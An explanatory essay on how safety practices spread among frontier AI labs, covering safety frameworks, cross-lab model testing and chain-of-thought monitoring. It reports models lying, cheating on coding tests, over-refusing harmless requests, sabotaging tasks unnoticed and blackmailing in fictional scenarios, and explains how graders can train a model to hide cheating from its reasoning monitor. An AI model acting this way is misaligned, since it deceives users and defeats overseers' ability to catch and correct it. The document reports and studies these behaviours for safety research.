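FAR.AI, a Berkeley research nonprofit, has run Alignment Workshops since 2023, often alongside a big machine learning conference so that many of the guests are already in town. Each workshop typically draws more than a hundred people from companies, universities, nonprofits and governments. FAR.AI puts many of the talks online, but the conversations between talks, which leave no public record, are probably more useful to someone who wants to know whether a rival's method works.

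The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Each meeting produces a joint statement, which shows outsiders what the group agreed on but not who had to be persuaded. Most of the participants are academics and policy experts, who can't commit a company to anything.

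Shared offices let researchers talk much more often. The best known is Constellation in Berkeley, which Redwood Research started and which now runs independently. People from several AI safety organisations work there, and it hosts visiting researchers. People who eat lunch together every week can discuss half-finished ideas that they wouldn't put in a paper, and may find out early that an idea has already failed elsewhere.

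Private conversation can also reveal exactly where two people disagree. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* describes a conversation between its writer, who had argued with Anthropic's staff for years, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works there. They discussed the chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. They agreed that a 15 per cent chance would greatly affect what Anthropic should do, but Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5 per cent. The writer admitted that if he believed 5 per cent, he wouldn't be sure how to weigh that danger against catastrophic misuse.

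Thanks to that conversation, the two men knew which number to argue about. The public knows this only because one of them wrote it down, and most such conversations probably go unrecorded.

Critics sometimes see a lab's plans before the public does. In early 2023 Sam Altman showed Soares a draft of an OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Soares later published his notes as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, giving outsiders a rare chance to compare what he told Altman with what OpenAI published.

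### Joint papers and people who change jobs

In June 2016, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned some broad worries about AI into problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on. Three worked at Google Brain and one each at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper helped give the field a common vocabulary, including the term "scalable oversight".

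"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrates how small the field is, since its authors went on to work at several labs and in government. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI, then started a nonprofit whose testing team became METR, and in April 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, later helped write its 2022 alignment plan.

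*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) laid the groundwork for training chatbots on human feedback. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on it at DeepMind, while Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on it at OpenAI. Researchers at competing labs still write papers together, including one in 2025 on reading models' chains of thought. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models.

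A list of authors shows that people at two labs worked together, but readers can learn little from it about who convinced whom. Every employer also has to accept the final text, so the most commercially sensitive disagreements are likely to be left out.

Views spread more when researchers change employers. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he developed the company's approach to alignment research, and he now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. Schulman also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, though he stayed only a few months. Within two years of MIRI challenging Anthropic and other labs to produce their own alignment plans, two of the three people who wrote OpenAI's plan had worked at Anthropic.

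Researchers can change labs fairly easily in California, where courts won't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. They can't take confidential documents or code, but they will remember which experiments weren't worth running. Researchers who have worked at more than one lab can also compare them more easily. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike lists worrying behaviour in models from OpenAI (his former employer), Anthropic (his current one) and xAI. He writes that OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot" and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to cheating on coding tests.

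A lab doesn't necessarily adopt a newcomer's whole outlook. Anthropic published its essay more than a year before Leike arrived, so his move can't explain the views in it. He may also have chosen Anthropic because he already agreed with those views.

### Outside groups that work with several labs

METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute have tested models from more than one frontier lab, in some cases before release. Their staff may therefore know more about how the labs compare than people at any single lab do. If two companies have the same gap in their monitoring, a tester who has worked with both may be the only person able to notice.

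Outside groups such as METR can make labs more alike even if the labs have no direct contact. After METR designs a test for one company, the others may soon want to run it too. Outside groups can also tell everyone about a weakness in general terms, if they don't reveal whose model had it.

Outside evaluators' independence depends partly on how they are funded. METR says it doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The UK institute grew out of a government taskforce started in 2023 with £100 million. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon. Public money makes the institute less dependent on the labs, but it still needs their cooperation to see a model before release.

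All three groups have to keep what the labs show them confidential. When a lab redacts evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's assessment of the company's research speed, readers have to trust that the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

### What researchers can't tell one another

Confidentiality agreements restrict what current and former employees can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI ended the practice after journalists reported it. Ordinary agreements to protect trade secrets remain in place throughout the industry.

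Labs also keep most of their training methods to themselves. According to one reader's summary of Anthropic's 2023 essay, the company divided its research into three kinds and did not publish the kind meant to make models more capable. Suppose Heron's makers announce that a new training method has almost stopped it from lying. Researchers at another lab can't tell whether the method would work for them unless they know how Heron was trained before that, and its makers may want to keep that secret.

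Labs have a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one. As a commenter on Anthropic's essay pointed out, a competitor can learn most of what it needs to know just from hearing that something is possible. Another commenter claimed that OpenAI's employees had heard about Claude's abilities before Anthropic released it, and guessed, with about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly in response. Even if the guess is wrong, the friendships through which researchers discuss safety can also speed up a race between labs.

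Private exchanges may influence labs without leaving any evidence. The DeepMind slides mention in passing that one team was working on evaluations of dangerous capabilities "in collaboration with other labs", but do not name the labs or describe what they shared. If two of those labs later adopted similar tests, an outsider couldn't know whether one had persuaded the other or whether both had, for example, read the same paper.

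### Who is missing?

The 2022 challenge was addressed to labs with "a stated concern for existential risk", which meant only Anthropic and DeepMind. When DeepMind's team replied, one reader asked for plans from Google Brain, Meta and the start-up Adept, but nobody in the discussion asked for one from a Chinese company.

Chinese labs are largely absent from these circles. English-language forums and offices in Berkeley are inconvenient for them, and the US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a matter of national security. DeepSeek has, however, described its training methods in more detail than the leading American labs usually do, and released models that anyone can download and study. This lets Western researchers learn a fair amount about how DeepSeek trains its models, but they can learn very little about how it expects to align much stronger ones.

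Distance also keeps people out of these discussions, although they extend beyond the Bay Area to London, where Google DeepMind, Apollo and the UK institute are based. An academic in Nairobi or São Paulo is much less likely to hear about an idea while its authors can still easily change it. Many researchers who study AI's current harms don't accept the assumption behind the discussions, that superhuman systems are coming and could escape human control. They have little reason to join a forum devoted to that assumption, so the people who accept it hear fewer objections.

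Even people who take part aren't equally influential. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the critic of MIRI's approach argued that if a famous group's criticism carries weight even when it is flawed, people in weaker positions who disagree will keep quiet. A commenter on LessWrong complained that ordinary readers, including most elected officials, couldn't follow the argument at all, and thought that a small group taking risks for everyone had a duty to explain itself.

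### Does closeness spread shared errors?

During the argument over drafts, Bensinger worried that when people circulate a document privately before publishing it, each of them shifts a little towards the others' views. He thought readers then count their agreement as several pieces of independent evidence when it came from one source. He also described "phantom updates", in which people adopt a view because they wrongly believe that everyone else holds it.

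For example, suppose three researchers tell a fourth that a new monitor works on Heron. She starts with even odds that it does, and thinks a colleague is twice as likely to recommend a monitor that works as one that doesn't. If the three reached their opinions separately, the odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent. But if two of them are repeating what the first told them, she has only one independent opinion, and the odds are 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent.

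Some evidence suggests that the labs' plans share blind spots. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares describes how a system might come to deceive people as it gets better at solving problems, even if its developers had trained it not to. He could not find this danger discussed in the plans from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind's alignment team, or in anything else by a major lab. Researchers who reject his theory of why alignment is hard might have left the problem out on purpose. But if he is right, comparing the three plans with one another would not have revealed the mistake.

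The critics aren't independent of one another either. One reader spent about two hours on a reply to the challenge, listed 13 points, and then tried to trace their sources, as Yudkowsky had asked. Three seemed original and three came almost directly from MIRI. The reader was unsure about the other seven but thought they probably drew on earlier reading, much of it MIRI's. Treating this reply as a second opinion alongside MIRI's would have meant counting some of the same arguments twice.

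Years of contact haven't made everyone agree. Krakovna and Shah described their methods for building aligned models as similar to OpenAI's, but they were less confident that the methods would work by default. They relied more on interpretability and on tests for dangerous capabilities, and less on AI systems doing alignment research. Without contact, though, each lab would have to discover for itself mistakes that another had already made.

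The danger is probably greatest for assumptions that nobody in the group thinks to question, such as the idea that progress will be roughly continuous, which both OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on. Inviting people who don't share the assumption would help, as would asking everyone to write down their opinion before they hear anyone else's. More meetings among the same people won't do much. Labs could also note where each of their main assumptions came from, as the 13-point reader did in a single footnote.

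## How did safety frameworks spread between labs, and did they hold?

Safety frameworks are probably the best-documented case of an idea moving between frontier labs. A nonprofit helped develop the idea in 2023, Anthropic adopted it that September, and by March 2025 twelve companies had published a framework of some kind. But similar documents don't prove that the labs persuaded one another, or that any of them would keep its promises when doing so became difficult.

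### A test of influence

Four questions help to judge whether an exchange between labs changed what one of them does:

- **Timing:** did the practice follow the exchange?
- **Acknowledgement:** does the lab, or someone with inside knowledge, credit the exchange?
- **Rival causes:** could something else, such as a law or an accident, explain the change?
- **Persistence:** did the lab keep the practice once it became costly?

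Suppose engineers at another company tell the makers of Heron, an AI agent, in March that they record everything their own agents do, and Heron's makers start doing the same in June. The timing is consistent with the conversation having led to the change, and the evidence is much stronger if their head of security says she got the idea from it. But if Heron deleted a customer's files in May, the accident might have led to the same decision anyway. If Heron's makers stop keeping records in September to save money, the conversation had an effect, but it didn't last.

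### From METR to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, says he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of safety frameworks and pitch it to companies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that they wanted to give companies a reason to build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to create more agreement about the risks. He says that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal.

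Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023 and called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The evidence for this first step is good on both timing and acknowledgement. Karnofsky has an interest in his own idea seeming important, but he was there, and no law at the time required anything similar.

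### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claimed, when it announced the third version of its own policy, that it had encouraged both companies, which it said had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind's came eight months after it. Anthropic was crediting itself, and it cited no statement from either company to support the claim.

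The frameworks may also have spread for other reasons. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies, including their approach to what it called "responsible capability scaling". Google DeepMind's first framework used the same phrase for the wider discussion it had drawn on. METR had also tested early models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so OpenAI could have got the idea from METR rather than from Anthropic.

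Competition for staff may also have helped frameworks spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. If he is right, a lab can influence a rival without their researchers discussing the subject. But he names no practice or company in this passage, so readers can't check whether this happened with safety frameworks.

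Anthropic's policy probably had some influence on the other two. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that METR influenced Anthropic, because governments were asking for the same thing at the same time.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments had a clearer effect on the companies that came later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

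METR's counts fit that deadline closely. In August 2024, METR compared three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve, and the December 2025 edition still lists twelve, from the same companies. If companies had mainly been learning from one another, a few more would probably have published frameworks in the nine months after the deadline.

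Not every signatory met the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list, named six that had published no framework by the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). METR also didn't count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. That left 12 of the 20 signatories with a framework that METR counted.

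Most companies got the idea of a safety framework through governments. The labs still had some influence on these later companies, because those that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to write a kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI had already written.

### What the companies copied

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
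| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Every company kept the right to change its framework, and a third set no conditions for halting development. Three had no capability thresholds, which are central to the original idea. Without a threshold, it is hard to say that a company should have acted by now.

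The companies also agreed more about misuse than about misalignment. According to METR, eleven frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons, six cover AI that automates AI research, and only three (from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI) name misalignment or loss of control as a risk. So the frameworks mostly aimed to stop people from misusing models, which may be why they did so little to produce alignment plans.

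These counts include Anthropic under both kinds of halting condition because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later.

### The safeguards that held

Anthropic mostly followed its framework early on, with some small failures. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

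The policy had its first demanding test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its best model wouldn't help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic then activated its ASL-3 protections, which included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky describes how much work this took. Staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should get an exemption.

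Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without something very similar to the policy, because the work depended on busy people in many departments. He isn't sure it was worth the effort. But Anthropic kept these safeguards under the new policy, and some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. This is good evidence that a framework can change what a lab does, even at some cost to its business.

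Security was less clear-cut. Some employees thought ASL-3 meant that even a technically skilled colleague with access to a model couldn't steal it, while others had an easier standard in mind. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the security standard, arguing that the threats in question didn't require such protection. That may be true, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before it took effect.

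### What version 3 changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

The difference is largest for AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a system make a strong argument that no user, including a government, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with it. That would probably require security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central records of its AI development, alignment assessments and public reports, but it does not commit to a particular level of safety.

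Anthropic replaced its general pledge to pause with three narrower promises that depend on its competitors. In these promises, "highly capable" means able to double the pace of AI progress from its 2018–2024 rate.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
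| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall standard, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The third promise is unusual because it commits a lab in writing to learn from its rivals. But the table leaves out the case where Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safeguards, in which Anthropic can continue under some conditions. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies would create most of the danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. It must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and governments.

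Anthropic added some obligations as well. It must now publish a safety roadmap and, every three to six months, a risk report that also covers any internal model posing significant extra risk. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Later amendments were smaller. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should, though the policy didn't require it to. Later that month, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

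### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that no single company controls the overall risk. Suppose five labs each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one of the five labs stops, the risk falls only from 9.6 per cent to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks it might even rise, because the least careful companies would set the pace and a careful lab that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. But all five labs can use this argument to justify continuing, and if they all do, the risk stays at 9.6 per cent.

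Anthropic also found that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence this ambiguous was unlikely to do so.

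The third reason was that the higher levels looked impossible for a company to reach alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the think tank RAND found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from governments. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that the old policy made it harder to be honest about risk. Staff knew that declaring a model to have crossed one of the highest thresholds would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision. He expects people to find it easier to write honestly without that requirement.

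He also doubts the old promise was worth much. He doesn't believe any frontier lab would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he thinks a company that had made the promise only to look good would abandon it.

### Competitor clauses at other labs

Before Anthropic made its safeguards depend on competitors, METR had suggested a similar exception. In its original 2023 post on these policies, which Karnofsky quotes, METR wrote that a company might continue its work if others were rushing ahead dangerously and it had tried everything else. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also allowed it to revise important commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

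OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

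In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. Meta's thresholds may also depend on competitors, though less obviously. They are based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model might fall below the threshold if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible.

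The exception therefore spread along with the pledge. OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these about what a company must do before it lowers its standards. None of the companies lets a rival or an independent body decide whether the conditions have been met, and a lab in a close race has an incentive to judge its competitors' safeguards harshly.

### The critics' reply

Critics of version 3 mostly accept that one company can't make the whole industry safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. He thinks Anthropic is now asking for trust in place of commitments. The company promises a "strong argument" but decides for itself whether it is strong, and he thinks a lab that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. He asks whether even people who trust Anthropic would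 want OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to judge their own arguments.

He also says that a company that has promised to pause has to make sure it can, for instance by planning what its staff and customers would do. Without the promise, it may not prepare, and then pausing becomes harder even if its leaders want to.

Some of his complaints are weaker. He notes that the new policy no longer covers cyber attacks or nuclear and radiological weapons, but Anthropic still assesses all three under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from December 2025 that it uses to meet legal requirements. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the framework has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its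 Mythos model.

Karnofsky and the critics disagree most about how a promise affects labs before they have to keep it. Mowshowitz thinks the old pledge put more useful pressure on other labs than the new reports will. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure inside Anthropic came from having a public goal that its leaders supported, so employees would be embarrassed to miss it. His account of the classifiers supports this, but the old pledge was still in force at the time, so we can't tell from his account how well public goals work without a pledge.

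### Anthropic reaches the threshold

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted by Mowshowitz. She wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of METR's evidence and Anthropic's policy.

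Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

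Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if a model crossed the equivalent line. Under the new one, it has to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are demonstrably safe. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than nine months before announcing that it had reached a threshold of this kind. Nobody can know whether it would have kept the pledge, but a promise has not held if a company removes it shortly before it would become hard to keep, even if the company's reasons were good.

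Anthropic then slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November, besides the delay to pre-training described earlier, it announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. Anthropic's decision suggests that a lab will sometimes give something up without a binding rule. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait its own chief executive recommended, and Anthropic can reverse the decision.

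### Scoring companies against their promises

Most outside studies look at many promises at once. In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what each of the sixteen companies had made public.

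OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what a company had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A company that scored zero may therefore have kept its promise in ways that outsiders can't confirm.

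*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The study graded what the companies wrote, so a company could score well and still ignore its own framework.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52 per cent if it adopted all the best practices already present in the frameworks. The highest-scoring company could raise its score by about half by copying its competitors, but it would still miss nearly half of what the criteria require.

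## Has joint technical work changed how labs train and test models?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and 41 people from labs, universities and research institutes wrote a paper on keeping models' written reasoning useful for safety. In both projects, researchers at competing labs worked together more closely than they would if one lab simply copied another's safety framework, which it can do without looking at the other's models. The labs have since published enough about their own practice for outsiders to ask four questions about each case: did practice change after the joint work, does the lab credit that work, could something else explain the change, and has the change lasted?

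### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal alignment tests on models that the other had already released, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

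Each lab tested the other's models through the API that any developer can pay to use, rather than through ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can have extra filters. Each also agreed to relax some of the safeguards outside its models that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, while OpenAI could read Claude's and quoted several passages. The labs showed each other their results before publishing, to avoid major misunderstandings.

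OpenAI tested whether the models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed. Anthropic focused on sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), help with harmful requests, whistleblowing, self-preservation, and the ability to sabotage a task unnoticed. For much of its testing, Anthropic used an AI auditor built on Claude that held simulated conversations with each model, and another copy of Claude graded them.

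| Test | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
| Scheming in 13 simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the two companies |
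| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4 per cent of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1 per cent |
| Blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 did so in 9 per cent of runs, o4-mini in 1 per cent |

Anthropic had to modify the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so its results for those two models aren't directly comparable with its results for others. Overall, it found no model "egregiously misaligned" and judged o3 at least as well aligned as its own models.

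### Where the two labs' methods disagreed

OpenAI and Anthropic measured different kinds of refusal, so a reader who looked only at refusals might conclude from OpenAI's report that Claude was the overcautious model and from Anthropic's that o3 was. OpenAI counted how often a model declined to answer factual questions, where a refusal may accurately signal that the model lacks the answer. The refusals in Anthropic's count were of requests that carried little risk. Even on the factual questions, Claude's caution didn't clearly make it better or worse. In one of OpenAI's two tests, Claude and o3 had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

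OpenAI usually tested Claude with extended reasoning on, while Anthropic left it off in its main audit. This difference can greatly affect results. When OpenAI asked models to act as maths tutors and not give away the answer, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning.

Each lab had also designed its tests around its own models. OpenAI developed most of its scheming tasks by looking for ways to make its smaller reasoning models fail, which should have made its own models look worse. Anthropic's test set-up was built for Claude, which probably made Anthropic's own models look better. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations. The Claude models were much better at sabotaging a task unnoticed, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the set-up, which discarded the other models' hidden reasoning between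 turns.

OpenAI found a similar problem in its own grading. It tried about 20 variations on each of 60 forbidden questions, and its automatic grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading the answers, staff concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which often marked polite redirections as failures. A lab that tests only its own models may not notice this kind of error, because its grader is suited to the way those models refuse.

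Anthropic's methods also sometimes gave conflicting results. In its main audit, o3 resisted misuse better than Opus 4, but a second, more independent AI auditor found that o3 had no advantage over the Claude models. These results are more reliable for showing that a model can behave badly than for showing which company's models are safer, and both labs warned against treating them as a ranking.

### What the labs did with the results

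OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, released in early August, but didn't say that Anthropic's tests had led to them. Testing had ended only about a month before the release, so OpenAI would have had little time to use the results in training. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, went beyond what it normally prioritised. It also wanted labs to have more standard testing tools.

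Anthropic said it had learned about its models' limitations from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tests. It reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, was considerably better on misuse and somewhat better on sycophancy, but again it did not credit the exercise for these improvements.

Going by the acknowledgements, the exercise helped both labs examine their tests, and Anthropic says it improved some of them. Neither lab named a change to its training that it wouldn't have made anyway.

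OpenAI expected future rounds to be easier with better tools, but neither report gave a date for another. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated tests to remain "a small part" of Anthropic's work, because they take a lot of organising and each lab knows its own models best. They preferred to publish tests that anyone could run. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents build test environments for other models. A rival can use Petri without negotiating with Anthropic, but it won't get the relaxed safeguards or the early exchange of results that OpenAI and Anthropic arranged in 2025.

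### Why graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning

OpenAI noticed that when its o3 model planned to lie, it typically said so in its reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 4 often avoided words connected with lying, even when it went on to mislead someone. This made o3 easier to monitor, and OpenAI referred readers to a paper that researchers from both labs helped write.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that models' written reasoning gives labs a valuable but fragile way to catch bad behaviour. Eleven of the 41 authors worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, and each of those labs had one of the three senior authors. The first two authors came from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. All 41 signed as individuals, so the paper didn't commit their employers to anything.

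Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its intentions in writing. First, a transformer, the type of network behind almost all frontier models, can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. To reason for longer, it must write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, a model may tend to write out its reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it, though training can change this tendency.

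Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, cheats on 100 of 1,000 programming tasks and mentions the cheating in its reasoning on 90 of them. Its makers add a grader that reads the reasoning and takes off points for any mention of cheating. Heron can now raise its score either by cheating less or by mentioning it less. If it ends up cheating on 60 tasks and mentioning it on six, cheating has fallen by only 40 per cent, but mentions of it have fallen by 93 per cent, so its makers might think they have almost solved the problem.

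Graders can also affect the reasoning without reading it. The same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding answers for looking good may make the reasoning look good too. A lab that repeatedly uses a monitor to find and fix faults in its training may end up, over many runs, with models whose faults the monitor misses.

Training on reasoning doesn't always do this damage. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes experiments in which researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards, one of which applied to the reasoning. Monitors stopped working well when the two rewards conflicted, as Heron's rewards do when cheating earns points and admitting it loses them. When the rewards didn't conflict, the reasoning stayed informative. The researchers used only two artificial tasks, so a lab would be unwise to rely on this distinction in a large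 training run.

### What the paper asked developers to do

Korbak and colleagues made three requests:

1. Develop good tests of how easily people or monitors can learn a model's intentions from its reasoning, a property they call monitorability.
2. Publish the results in system cards.
3. Take the results into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

For example, if monitorability fell during training, a lab might go back to an earlier version of the model. If a lab chose a new design that made the reasoning harder to monitor, it should explain the decision in the system card.

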